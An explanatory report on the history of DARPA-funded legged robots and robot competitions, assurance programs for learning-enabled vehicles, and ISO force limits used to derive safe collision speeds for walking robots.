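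The Marines used Cujo only for supply runs. It was too loud for tactical work and could not cross some terrain. It was also too bulky to fit in the Osprey aircraft with the Marines, so another group had to hand it over after they landed.

Maj. Christopher Orlowski, who by then managed the program for DARPA, told Popular Science in *Marines Prepare For Future War With Robot Horses And Swimming Trucks* that DARPA had met its goal of showing that a legged robot could carry 350 to 400 pounds. The Marine Corps had to decide whether it wanted one. News broke in December 2015 that the Corps had put the robots into storage and planned no further experiments.

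The Marine Corps dropped its robot mule mainly because it was noisy. Kyle Olson, a spokesman for the Warfighting Laboratory, told Stars and Stripes that the Marines saw "a loud robot that's going to give away their position". They also did not know how to repair it in the field, according to Hsu's *Walking Military Robots Stumble Toward the Future*. Clark's *Marine Corps Sends Robotic Mule To The Glue Factory* (2015) adds that it was unclear how a robot mule would fit into a foot patrol. Development had cost more than $42 million, which matches the original contract plus the 2013 extension.

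Raibert replied that each generation of his robots had been 10 to 20 times quieter than the last, and that LS3 was about as quiet as a car or a Humvee. If he meant sound power, a tenfold cut is 10 decibels, which people hear as roughly half as loud. His comparison may well be fair, but infantry on patrol usually don't want to make as much noise as a car. LS3 could have met DARPA's 70-decibel limit and still been useless for an ambush. The agency had set targets for noise, load and range, and the noise limit was probably too high for the infantry who would have to walk beside the robot.

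Boston Dynamics already had a quieter robot. In September 2015, Marines at Quantico tried a 160-pound, battery-powered early version of Spot, sending it into buildings ahead of them to look around corners. Capt. James Pineiro of the Warfighting Laboratory said Spot had exceeded the laboratory's targets (Keenan, 2015, *Four-legged robot runs toward potential future with Marine infantry*).

Spot could not do LS3's job. It carried about 40 pounds, so the Marines would have needed ten of them to replace one LS3. It also could not follow a squad on its own. An operator had to drive it with a laptop and a game controller, and the squads LS3 was supposed to serve had only seven to nine people. The lack of autonomy also counted against Spot as a scout, and it went into storage with LS3.

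### From hydraulics to electric motors

DARPA also paid for robots designed to run fast. Boston Dynamics' Cheetah reached 28.3 miles per hour on a laboratory treadmill in 2012, powered by a hydraulic pump outside the robot. WildCat, a version that carried its own engine, ran outdoors at up to 19 miles per hour and was so loud that people three buildings away complained.

MIT built a different Cheetah in the same DARPA program, with electric motors instead of hydraulics, so military funding did not always lead to gasoline engines and hydraulics. Raibert's method of balancing did not depend on them either. *Design, Control and Energy Minimization Strategies for a Legged Robot*, a McGill University thesis, describes a 15-kilogram hopping robot that ran at 1.2 m/s on two small electric motors. Its controller borrowed heavily from Raibert's, and only the part that regulated hopping height needed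 changing. Gasoline and hydraulics were hard to avoid when a robot had to carry a heavy load over a long distance.

The Spot that companies can now buy came from a civilian request. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, which then owned Boston Dynamics, asked whether Raibert could make a robot of about 60 pounds that would be less intimidating in a home with people. The robot that the Marines tested still had hydraulic legs, powered by a battery-driven pump. For Page, the company built its first fully electric prototype, which was the size of today's Spot. Page's requirements were nearly the opposite of DARPA's, and the new robot had no engine or hydraulics and did not need to carry 400 pounds.

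Spot kept the four legs and dynamic balance, and it extends the idea behind the foot-placement rule, which is to act on where the body is about to be. Raibert says its software predicts the next second or so of motion, accounting for obstacles and footholds, then recalculates about a tenth of a second later. BigDog had needed years of work and an expert driver on the Guadalcanal Trail. When Boston Dynamics went back there with an electric forerunner of Spot, a complete amateur drove the robot up and down the trail on the first try.

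Electric motors have since displaced hydraulics in most new legged robots. Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic version of its humanoid, Atlas, in 2024 and replaced it with an electric one. Control methods are changing less completely. The newer approach is to train a neural network by trial and error in a simulator, then load it onto the robot. Robotics Reference's *Legged Robot Dynamics & Control*, an unsigned online guide, describes these networks as increasingly replacing hand-designed controllers. DARPA had pushed for learned walking as early as 2005, with LittleDog.

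## What did DARPA's robot competitions reward?

In 2004 DARPA began offering cash prizes for robotics, as well as paying for research by teams it chose. For each competition it set a task, published rules and offered the prize for the best result. Congress had authorized such prizes, up to $10 million a year, for work with potential military applications. DARPA steered the competitors mainly through its rules, which gave them little reason to work on anything that didn't earn points or save time.

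| Competition | Course | How DARPA chose the winner | First prize | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, 2004 | 142 miles of desert | Fastest finish within 10 hours | $1 million | None of 15 vehicles finished |
| Grand Challenge, 2005 | 132 miles of desert | Fastest finish within 10 hours | $2 million | 5 of 23 finished, 4 of them in time |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | About 60 miles of streets with traffic | Fastest finish within 6 hours, obeying traffic rules | $2 million | 6 of 11 finished |
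| Robotics Challenge Finals, 2015 | Eight disaster tasks | Most tasks in an hour, then fastest time | $2 million | 3 of 23 teams completed every task |
| Subterranean Challenge final, 2021 | Tunnels, city structures and caves | Most objects located in an hour | $2 million | Top two teams each located 23 of 40 objects |

### The desert races

The military purpose of the races came from Congress, which set a goal in the defense authorization for 2001 that a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The law referred to "unmanned remotely controlled technology", which could include a vehicle that a soldier drives by radio. DARPA's rules were stricter and required vehicles to be fully autonomous "at all times" on the course (DARPA, 2006), so no team could win with better remote control.

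On March 13, 2004, 15 vehicles set out across the Mojave Desert in DARPA's first race. Carnegie Mellon's went farthest, about seven miles, before it took a hairpin turn too fast. Another crashed into a fence, and a third went into reverse when it came to some sagebrush. The next day, DARPA announced a second race.

The 2005 race drew applications from 195 teams. DARPA visited 118 of them, tested 43 vehicles at a speedway and let 23 start. It chose a route like that of a military resupply mission, with tunnels, more than 50 sharp turns and a steep pass beside a sheer drop. Teams received the exact route only two hours before they started. Stanford's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen SUV, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the next vehicle. TerraMax, a huge truck built by Oshkosh, also finished, but needed about 13 hours of driving over two days.

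DARPA set speed limits of 10 to 40 miles per hour along the route, and a vehicle that always drove at the limit would have taken about six hours. Stanley took less than an hour longer, so a more powerful engine would have gained it little. Success depended on telling safe ground from unsafe ground quickly enough to keep up the permitted speed. DARPA concluded that every vehicle had been mechanically capable of finishing and that the contest was "in large measure a software race". Stanford's team had expected this from the start, so it bought a vehicle that could already handle the terrain and was testing a rough version of the whole system in the field by December 2004, ten months before the race.

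The 2005 race cost DARPA about $9.8 million, including the prize. That was less than Martin Marietta's first contract for the Autonomous Land Vehicle two decades earlier, even without adjusting for inflation. But DARPA did not let teams charge their expenses to government contracts, so sponsors and volunteers supplied much of the money and labor. Stanford's sponsors included Volkswagen and Red Bull. The 43 semifinalist teams had more than 1,000 members. DARPA also wanted to attract people who had never worked with the Defense Department, and a race was a good way to do it.

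### The Urban Challenge

After the 2005 race, DARPA told Congress that future missions would require vehicles that could work closely with people, on foot and in other vehicles, in places such as cities. The desert course had not tested this ability. In *R&D, DARPA style*, Kash (2007) counted 53 teams preparing for the next competition, which DARPA held in November 2007 at a former air base in Victorville, California.

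The vehicles had to complete a simulated supply mission through a network of streets while obeying California's traffic laws. They had to wait their turn at junctions, merge, park and share the road with other robots and human-driven cars. Carnegie Mellon's Boss finished first, Stanford's Junior second and Virginia Tech's Odin third. MIT's and Cornell's vehicles collided at low speed.

DARPA penalized vehicles that broke the traffic rules, so considerate driving now affected who won. But DARPA left out pedestrians and traffic lights, so a team could win $2 million with a vehicle that could not recognize a person crossing the street. The human drivers on the course were professionals who knew they were sharing the road with robots.

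### Eight tasks for a disaster robot

DARPA launched the Robotics Challenge in 2012, after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster. It justified the competition by noting that the Defense Department's strategic plan included humanitarian and disaster relief. The agency wanted robots that could move through damaged places, use human tools, make some decisions by themselves, and take orders from people with little or no training in robotics.

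Some research groups had good software but no suitable robot, so DARPA held a contest in June 2013 in which teams controlled a simulated one. It planned to give real robots to about six of the best teams. Boston Dynamics built the real robot, Atlas, for DARPA. Atlas was 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 330 pounds. At its debut that July, it depended on a cable for power and computing. As with LittleDog, DARPA had settled most of the mechanical design before these teams started work.

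At the Trials in Florida that December, 16 teams attempted eight separate tasks, with up to 30 minutes for each. The robots got their power through cords, and safety lines kept them from hitting the ground if they fell. Gill Pratt, the program manager, had said he would be thrilled if one team earned half of the 32 points, and four teams did. The top scorer, a Japanese company called SCHAFT that Google had bought, later withdrew to work on a commercial product.

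For the Finals, held in Pomona, California, in June 2015, DARPA made the conditions harder. The robots had to complete all eight tasks in one run of about an hour, without power cords or safety lines. They had to:

- drive a utility vehicle;
- get out of it;
- open a door and go through;
- turn a valve;
- cut a hole in a wall;
- pull a switch on the first day, or move a plug to another socket on the second;
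- clear a path through debris or walk over uneven cinder blocks;
- climb four stairs.

Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* compared the competition's tasks with DARPA's 2012 announcement and found that only one had survived without becoming easier. Four stairs had replaced the industrial ladder, and robots had to cut a small hole instead of breaking through a concrete wall. The plug had no prongs and stayed in place with magnets.

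### How the rules influenced the robots

DARPA disrupted communications to imitate a disaster. At the Trials, it periodically slowed the connection to 100 kilobits per second and added a half-second delay, according to Communications of the ACM. For the Finals, it planned outages of up to a minute, although a link of about 9,600 bits per second stayed on throughout. A 100-kilobyte photograph would take about 83 seconds to arrive over that link. An operator who relied on live video to move each joint would have wasted most of the hour.

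Pratt changed the rules to push teams away from controlling individual joints, according to Robohub's *DARPA announces new challenges, teams and research goals for the DRC’s finale*. In a typical system at the Finals, the operator marked a valve in an image, and the robot measured it, planned the reach and kept its balance.

The rules did less to encourage teams to build robots that could understand their surroundings. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, who competed as the team WPI-CMU, argues that competitors relied too heavily on human operators and the slow link to make up for weak perception. DARPA had also revealed many details of the course, including the valve type, door handle and vehicle model, so most teams wrote a single plan for each task. Even the winning team, from the South Korean university KAIST, had trouble because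 a drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practiced with.

Running without cables made batteries and heat more important. The motors in Atlas's forearms could overheat and shut down, while KAIST and SCHAFT had put a lot of work into cooling. The mostly flat floor also made wheels attractive. KAIST's humanoid, DRC-Hubo, could kneel and roll on wheels at its knees, and several other successful robots combined limbs with wheels or tracks. Some of these robots skipped the cinder blocks, since DARPA let them clear a path through debris instead.

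DARPA ranked teams by the number of tasks completed and used time only to break ties. The German team NimbRo completed seven tasks in 34 minutes but placed fourth, behind three teams that completed all eight in 44 to 55 minutes.

### KAIST's win and the falls

DRC-Hubo drove well and got out of its vehicle faster than any other robot. It rolled to the door and stood still for several minutes before opening it. It finished in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. Running Man, an Atlas robot operated by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), took 50:26, and Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP took 55:15.

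KAIST had good reason to be slow. DARPA had originally announced that people could not help a fallen robot, but it later allowed this with a 10-minute penalty. KAIST beat IHMC by just under six minutes, so one such penalty would have put it behind IHMC and reduced its prize by $1 million. The team had no strategy for getting DRC-Hubo up after a fall and relied on not falling.

Many other robots fell. Popular Science argued that the penalty encouraged fragile designs, because a team could let people lift its robot and then continue. Only CHIMP got up by itself. It had four tracked limbs and was supposed to be too stable to fall, but it toppled just inside the door, where the floor sloped slightly, with its arms still stretched out in front.

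Atkeson and colleagues asked the teams what had gone wrong. Time pressure had affected the operators, and all of the top six teams reported a major operator error that caused a fall, a failed task or a long delay. The researchers had suspected that rushing made the robots lose their balance, but they found no fall caused by fast movement.

Software bugs also caused trouble for IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU, even though all three had tested extensively on copies of the course. One contributed to IHMC's fall on the stairs. A Japanese robot's estimate of the ground height was off by 4 centimeters, and it fell as it stepped off the cinder blocks. WPI-CMU's Atlas rarely ran for more than a few days without a part failing, and its two electric forearms seldom worked at the same time.

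The WPI-CMU team's software estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings, and froze the robot if it seemed about to push itself over. This gave the operator time to correct the mistake and prevented several falls.

The evidence is limited because teams volunteered their own explanations. Atkeson and colleagues conclude that, among teams that attempted every task, only CHIMP and their own robot would have been useful in a real disaster. That judgment favors their strategy, since their team, WPI-CMU, avoided falls by moving more slowly and finished seventh. But they also admit that they skipped most tasks at the rehearsal because DARPA did not allow safety lines and they feared that a fall would wreck their robot.

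They were also surprised that no robot held the stair railing or steadied itself against a wall. Each additional contact makes a robot more stable but complicates the calculations that control it. DARPA gave no extra points for moving safely, so a team could earn the same score by balancing without support.

### Disaster relief or urban combat?

At the 2013 Trials, Mark Gubrud, a physicist who opposes autonomous weapons, told The Verge that DARPA was presenting the competition as disaster relief but that "everybody knows what the real interest is". He thought DARPA ultimately wanted robots that could replace soldiers in urban combat.

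According to The Verge, DARPA expected such robots to defuse roadside bombs and watch dangerous areas as well as help with disaster relief. The skills were dual-use. In an NPR report published by KUNC, Illah Nourbakhsh, one of the few academic roboticists who had not taken military money, said that a robot able to operate a jackhammer could also handle an AK-47. Peter Singer of the Brookings Institution said that scientists often "kid themselves" that their work has nothing to do with war because they are not building a weapon.

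The tasks fit a damaged power plant much better than a battle. No robot had to hide, identify an enemy or move quickly under threat. As the competition went on, DARPA scaled back two tasks that would have been particularly useful to soldiers in a city, climbing a ladder and breaking through a wall. A program designed mainly to produce robot infantry would probably have kept them, although they may simply have been too difficult.

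Gubrud was therefore right that the military's interest went beyond disasters, but he inferred his stronger claim, that urban combat was the real purpose, from who was paying. Some competitors cared less about the program's purpose than about the research it supported. A member of the IHMC team told Servo Magazine that few funded programs matched the group's interest in walking robots and human-machine interfaces so closely.

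### The Subterranean Challenge

DARPA said openly that its next large robot competition, the Subterranean Challenge, was meant to help both "warfighters and first responders" explore underground places too dangerous for people. DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021) describes rescues in collapsed mines and caves, and missions in which robots search and map a space before service members enter.

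The final took place in September 2021 in a former limestone mine in Louisville, Kentucky. The course combined tunnels, city structures and caves, with darkness, smoke, mud, narrow passages and moving obstacles. DARPA placed 40 objects in it, such as backpacks, phones and stand-ins for survivors. A team earned one point each time it identified an object correctly and reported its position to within 5 meters. Each team could submit only 45 reports, which discouraged guessing.

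Each team could have only one person supervising its robots during the run. DARPA allowed teleoperation, but radio signals travel poorly underground, and one person could not drive several robots at once. These conditions favored robots that could explore on their own and return with what they had found. DARPA also told teams to expect to lose some robots, which encouraged them to send a mixed group instead of a single expensive machine.

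Eight teams competed with real robots. CERBERUS, an international team, relied mainly on four ANYmal walking robots from the Swiss company ANYbotics. It tied with a team led by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, at 23 objects and won because it had reported its last object slightly earlier. Legged robots were now useful underground, but the winning team still missed 17 of the 40 objects in its hour-long run.

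### Emergency stops and empty courses

DARPA took safety seriously, but it relied mostly on keeping people away from the robots. In the 2005 desert race, it supplied every vehicle with a radio emergency stop, closed the route and started the vehicles five minutes apart. DARPA staff followed each one in a pickup truck and could halt it if they saw danger. They stopped TerraMax at sunset to protect the crew in the truck behind it.

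The Subterranean Challenge had a more elaborate system with three kinds of emergency stop. Each team needed its own wireless stop. DARPA staff carried a separate transmitter that could halt any robot weighing more than half a kilogram, and robots over 10 kilograms also needed a large red button. A robot had to become completely still within 30 seconds of a wireless signal, or within 5 seconds of someone pressing the button.

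These limits suited staff who had to collect robots from a closed course. A robot walking at 1 meter per second could travel 30 meters in 30 seconds, so stopping it after that long would be far too late to protect someone in its path. Only DARPA's own staff could enter the course, and the robots scored by locating objects. Teams therefore gained nothing from contact safety, which means limiting a robot's force and speed so that it doesn't injure people it touches.

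The Robotics Challenge robots were not ready for physical contact with people. Atkeson and colleagues would not touch their Atlas without two emergency stops and rubber gloves to protect them from its 480-volt supply. They believe that on the second day another robot, CHIMP, lost communication with its operators while driving and crashed the vehicle, although its team could easily have programmed it to stop. The crash endangered nobody because the course was closed.

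DARPA also left one of its four goals largely untested. It wanted people with little or no robotics training to be able to operate the robots. DARPA said the Finals would test this, but the teams used their own operators, who had practiced for months and still made serious mistakes. The results therefore showed almost nothing about how well a firefighter could operate a robot after a short lesson, or whether a frightened survivor would be safe beside one.

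DARPA has begun to address this in its newest robot competition, the Triage Challenge, in which robots find casualties and assess their injuries. The rules include a section on casualty safety (DARPA, 2026). In June 2026, DARPA allowed drones heavier than 300 grams to enter a building if they had propeller guards. It also told teams that an emergency stop should halt a ground robot's movement without turning off its power. This could be important for a legged robot, which may collapse onto an injured person when it loses power.

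### Where the people and methods went

Many people who learned to build self-driving vehicles for DARPA soon went to work for commercial companies. Popular Science's *Start Your Humanoids* reports that Google hired members of the top-scoring teams from 2005 and 2007 for its self-driving car program. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, started the program in 2009, and Chris Urmson, from Carnegie Mellon's winning team of 2007, later ran it. The program became Waymo, which now operates robotaxis.

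Atkeson and colleagues complained that automated driving firms were still "snapping up" students who knew about perception and autonomy, and expected this to slow the rest of robotics. Pratt was more relaxed about companies using the technology, and told The Guardian that DARPA didn't mind at all that Google wanted to "run with this thing".

The underground competition was closer to an existing commercial market. ANYbotics sells walking robots that inspect industrial sites, and Flyability, another member of CERBERUS, makes drones for confined spaces. Inspection customers need much of what DARPA had rewarded, including reliable navigation in dark places with poor radio reception. They often want to keep workers out of dangerous areas too, so a robot can be useful to them before it is ready to work among the public.

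The armed services benefited more slowly. Oshkosh transferred technology from TerraMax to an Army cargo truck and demonstrated it in January 2006, three months after the race. But by the 2015 deadline, the military was nowhere near Congress's goal of making a third of its ground combat vehicles unmanned. Army Technology describes putting autonomous vehicles into frontline units as a problem the Army is still trying to solve.

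With the car companies still focused on roads, DARPA returned to off-road driving in 2021 with RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency). The program aimed for vehicles that could cross unmapped terrain about as fast as a human driver.

RACER was a funded program rather than an open race. DARPA chose teams from Carnegie Mellon, the University of Washington and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gave them similar off-road vehicles, and tested their software repeatedly on unfamiliar terrain. It later added much heavier tracked vehicles, closer to what the Army might use in combat. Members of the Washington team founded Overland AI, which sells off-road autonomy to the military.

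## Which kinds of safety did military programs pay for?

A military funder that wants a safe robot may want it to keep its operator far from danger, stay under command, behave predictably, or avoid hurting people it touches. Achieving one of these aims doesn't guarantee the others. A bomb-disposal robot on a long radio link protects its operator even if it would crush a bystander's foot. A robot with a dependable stop button may still do something unexpected before anyone can press it.

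Defense funders asked for robots that kept soldiers away from danger, stayed under human command and behaved predictably. All three aims appear in DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), a solicitation for software that would let a robot survey a crowded city on its own after a soldier marked the area. DARPA listed "increased standoff for improved warfighter safety" among the benefits of autonomy. The robot would carry an "effects payload", a military term that usually means a weapon, and a human supervisor would control its use. DARPA also included predictability in its definition of a trustworthy system.

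DARPA considered bystanders. It wanted the software to tell friendly, hostile and neutral parties apart, and it asked for "strong guarantees of collision avoidance". It planned to measure the accuracy of the survey, the software's robustness and the validity of its safety claims, but not how hard the robot might hit someone. Omitting that measure is reasonable for a drone, which should never touch anyone, but would make less sense for a robot that walks beside people.

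What DARPA got for its money is clearer from the work of the teams it paid.

### Monitors for learning software

Several DARPA programs have paid for assurance, which is evidence from proof, testing or monitoring that a system will behave within stated limits. One motive was to get the armed services to use autonomous machines. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing for prospective bidders, quoted a Defense Department advisory board's warning that the department would not adopt autonomous systems without trust in them. It also cited a RAND Corporation estimate that traditional testing of self-driving cars could take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

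Machine learning made it harder to make a convincing safety case. Engineers can make one for an ordinary electronic brake because they have written down what its software should do, but not for a brake that relies on a neural network to spot obstacles, because nobody wrote the network's rules.

DARPA (2017) announced the Assured Autonomy program, saying it wanted to "enhance the predictability" of systems such as driverless vehicles and drones. The program was due to run from 2018 to 2022. Neema's illustrative targets included cutting the usual 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials by a factor of 1,000. Monitoring software was to use no more than 10 percent of a system's resources.

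Neema's example was an unmanned ship that would trail an evading vessel while obeying the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. Those rules protect other people's ships, so DARPA was paying for a kind of bystander safety that depended on the unmanned ship keeping its distance.

A team at Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, applied the program's ideas to a taxiing aircraft. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the center line, and this estimate guided the steering. The team could not prove that the network would always be right, so it surrounded the network with simpler software (Cofer, 2020, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*).

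Three monitors estimated the same distance by other means. One used GPS, another used a conventional program that detected the painted line, and a third used inertial sensors, which measure acceleration. A selector chose the monitor whose estimate had the highest confidence. If the aircraft was drifting too far, another program slowed or stopped it. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to recover, so the aircraft did not have to stop on a runway unnecessarily. The team generated both the selector and the program that controlled braking from formal specifications, with a mathematical proof that they were correct.

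To test the monitors, the team deliberately used a badly trained network. Its training images were all taken in the morning, and the team ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no failure rates, so it is hard to say how much the risk fell.

Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build a monitor that is easier to verify than the network it checks. This is easy for a painted line, but a monitor that had to tell a child from a bush might need a neural network of its own.

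Engineers call this combination of a capable controller, a monitor and a verified fallback a Simplex architecture. It remains the practical choice because, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), complete verification of realistic learning systems is still infeasible.

DARPA began its Explainable AI program in 2017 to make learning systems more predictable to their users. It wanted people to understand why a system had reached a decision, so that they would know when to rely on it. RISE, a method from the program, hides random parts of an image thousands of times and records how confident a network remains in its answer. It then produces a heat map of the parts that mattered most. An operator might discover from the map that the network was recognizing trucks by the road beneath them. But the map only explains a decision the network has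 already made, and it doesn't stop a robot from acting on that decision.

### Keeping control of a damaged vehicle

Soldiers often modify their vehicles, and vehicles get damaged. DARPA (2021) warned that systems operating outside their original design could "become unintentionally dangerous". Its Learning Introspective Control program paid for software that would detect modifications and damage and help the driver stay in control.

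In tests at Sandia National Laboratories in 2023, a person drove a small tracked robot with a joystick. On some courses, the organizers slowed the tracks without sending that information to the control software. *MAGIC-VFM* (2024) describes a controller that compared the robot's predicted motion with the motion its sensors measured. The controller treated the difference as a change in how the tracks were responding and adjusted its next commands. If the right track had weakened, for example, the robot would start to veer right, and the controller would learn to compensate.

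Across four exercises, the controller reduced errors in speed and turning rate by 19 to 64 percent. On a narrow, winding track, the robot avoided the walls but moved about 2.5 times more slowly than without the controller, because the software prioritized safety.

The percentages probably make the controller look better than it was. When it was off, the researchers compared the robot's motion with the joystick commands. When it was on, they compared the motion with a plan from other software that already allowed for the weakened track, which made the plan easier to follow than the joystick commands.

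Aurora Flight Sciences and MIT tested software from the same program on unmanned boats. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aurora Flight Sciences Demonstrates AI Control on USVs* reports how long the boats spent in a safe operating zone and how much faster they recovered from problems.

| Control | Time in safe zone | Cut in recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 63% | – |
| AI-assisted | 82% | 34% |
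| AI-guided | 94% | 61% |

DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024) invites readers to imagine half as many vehicle accidents. The tests did not measure accidents on that scale, but the hope is plausible because a vehicle that stays under control is less likely to hit anyone. The software would not make a collision less severe.

### Combining learning with rules

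ANSR, DARPA's program for the city survey, grew partly out of a weakness in the monitors. DARPA credited Assured Autonomy with useful tools for verifying and monitoring learning systems, but complained that unreliable learning software could trigger the safe fallback so often that the robot would fail its mission. DARPA therefore wanted learning software that triggered the fallback less often. It proposed combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit facts and rules, as Shakey's planner did.

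A team at Monash University in Australia built one such system for a simulated drone. The drone had five minutes to find particular cars, such as a red SUV, in a neighborhood with keep-out zones. Neural networks picked out possible cars in the camera images. A "world model" combined these sightings over time and rejected impossible ones, such as a car inside a wall. The drone then planned its route with A*, the path-finding algorithm from the Shakey project.

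Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2024) report in *NEUSIS* that the complete system found 61.8 percent of its targets, compared with 29.6 percent for a baseline that combined existing vision and planning software. Without the world model, it found 40.3 percent. But adding the world model made almost no difference when the researchers used the baseline's planner instead of their own.

This result was good for searching but reveals little about safety. The drone started with an exact map of fixed obstacles such as walls and trees, so avoiding them was much easier than it would be on an unfamiliar street. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (2024) describes a simulator that could add snow, fog and wind, and a government team that was to try to mislead the software. DARPA wanted performance to fall by less than 5 percent when such changes made the task harder.

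### Who paid for safe contact?

Most of the work on contact safety came from industry. Manufacturers traditionally kept industrial robots behind fences, so they did not need to know how hard a robot could safely press on someone. They needed to know this once they began to sell arms that could share a workspace with people.

German accident insurers paid for much of the research. They pay for workplace injuries, so they had an interest in the results. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) financed a study at the University of Mainz and planned to pass the results to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) committee writing limits for robots. The researchers pressed on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when each person began to feel pain. DGUV wanted a limit well below the level that causes injury, and regarded contact at that limit as merely unpleasant.

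In 2016, ISO published force and pressure limits for each part of the body in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that ISO carried the limits unchanged into the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots. In the revision, ISO also tells companies to judge the safety of each application instead of trusting a robot sold as "collaborative", since a gentle arm can still be dangerous if it is holding a knife.

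| Standard | Robots covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO/TS 15066 | Industrial robots that share space with workers | Published in 2016; contact limits now also in ISO 10218 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | First published in 2014 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | Committee draft |

The evidence behind the contact limits has gaps. The Mainz researchers applied pressure slowly, but many collisions are brief. For contacts shorter than half a second, ISO allows at least twice the force. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, call most of the limits preliminary because they came from unverified data in earlier literature. Their study exposed 112 volunteers to impacts and pinching. Insurers were involved again, and one of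 the researchers worked for BGHM, which insures workers in the wood and metal industries. In South Korea, Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, have since measured pain thresholds for impacts as well.

### How fast may a robot hit someone?

ISO sets limits on force, but an engineer who programs a robot needs to know how fast it may move. Zanella and colleagues show how to convert a force limit into a speed limit by modeling the robot and the body part as two masses connected by a spring, which represents soft tissue.

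When the robot hits, the tissue compresses until the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed. The force is greatest at that moment. The energy that has gone into the tissue is *½mv²*, where *v* is the robot's speed before the collision and *m* is the "reduced mass" of the pair:

*m = (robot mass × body mass) / (robot mass + body mass)*

A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* stores energy of *F²/2k*. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed:

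*v_max = F / √(mk)*

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the ISO figures for the chest as a force of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per meter and a mass of 40 kg. Doubling the force for a brief impact gives 280 newtons.

Suppose a 32 kg robot, slightly heavier than the 60-pound machine Larry Page asked Boston Dynamics to build, walks into someone's chest. The reduced mass is 32 × 40 / 72 = 17.8 kg, and the highest permissible speed is 280 / √(17.8 × 25,000), or about 0.42 m/s. For a 590 kg robot, a little heavier than a fully loaded LS3, the reduced mass is 37.5 kg and the limit is about 0.29 m/s.

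At a typical walking speed of about 1.4 m/s, the formula gives a force of roughly 930 newtons for the lighter robot and 1,350 for the heavier one, both more than three times the limit. A robot mule that stayed within the limit whenever someone might be in its way could not keep up with a squad.

The heavier robot weighs 18 times as much, yet its speed limit is only about a third lower. The formula assumes that the person can move backward, which limits how far the tissue compresses. For someone with their back to a wall, Zanella and colleagues recommend replacing the reduced mass with the robot's full mass, which makes the difference between the two robots' speed limits much larger.

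| Speed limit for a brief impact to the chest | 32 kg robot | 590 kg robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person can move backward | 0.42 m/s | 0.29 m/s |
| Person is against a wall | 0.31 m/s | 0.07 m/s |

ISO wrote the formula for robot arms, so it is only a rough guide to walking robots. For an arm, engineers count half the mass of the moving parts plus the mass of whatever the arm is carrying. A walking robot can hit someone with its whole mass behind the impact, so the calculations above use all of it. The formula also leaves out what happens after the first impact, when a heavy robot could knock someone over or fall on them.

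Another rule for robot arms would be even less suitable. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that the final draft of the revised ISO 10218 included a reduced-speed mode, in which any contact below 0.25 m/s counts as safe. That speed is more than three times the calculated limit for a 590 kg robot that pins someone against a wall.

Engineers can raise a robot's permissible speed by making it softer and quicker to stop. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) measured collisions with two robot arms. In one clamping test, a padded skin that triggered the emergency stop on contact allowed a speed of 0.45 m/s, compared with 0.13 m/s under the ISO formula.

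### When an emergency stop makes a robot fall

An emergency stop works well on an arm bolted to the floor because the motors lose power, brakes lock the joints, and the arm stays where it is. But a robot that balances dynamically, like Raibert's hopping machine, falls over if its controller stops correcting it. Modern walking robots have more legs, but many still depend on constant correction.

Cutting power to a legged robot can make its legs fold. Locking the joints doesn't reliably prevent a fall either, because a robot that freezes in midstride may have its weight beyond its feet and topple.

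A fall can be much worse than the collision the operator was trying to prevent. In the chest example, the tissue absorbs about 1.6 joules at the force limit. If the body of a 32 kg robot drops half a meter, it releases about 157 joules, roughly 100 times as much. Some of that energy would go into the ground or the robot, but a person underneath could still be badly hurt.

A safer approach, in line with DARPA's rule for the Triage Challenge, is for the robot to stop walking and lower itself to the ground before switching off. But the robot needs working motors and software to sit down, and a fault in either may be the reason someone pressed the button. Designers therefore need a simple backup controller they can trust when the main one fails, much like the fallback in the Collins aircraft. They also have to decide when to give up on a controlled stop and cut the power.

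Existing standards did not cover this problem. When ISO proposed a new standard, it noted that ISO 10218 did not address the risks of mobility and that ISO 13482 did not cover industrial workplaces. Companies were already using balancing robots in their facilities. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". It was still a working draft in June 2025, and ISO now lists it as a committee draft, an early version that national standards bodies can comment on.

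### Neglect or distance?

Insurers and manufacturers did most of the work on contact safety. Military funders probably did less because early military robots worked far from people, rather than out of disregard for bystanders.

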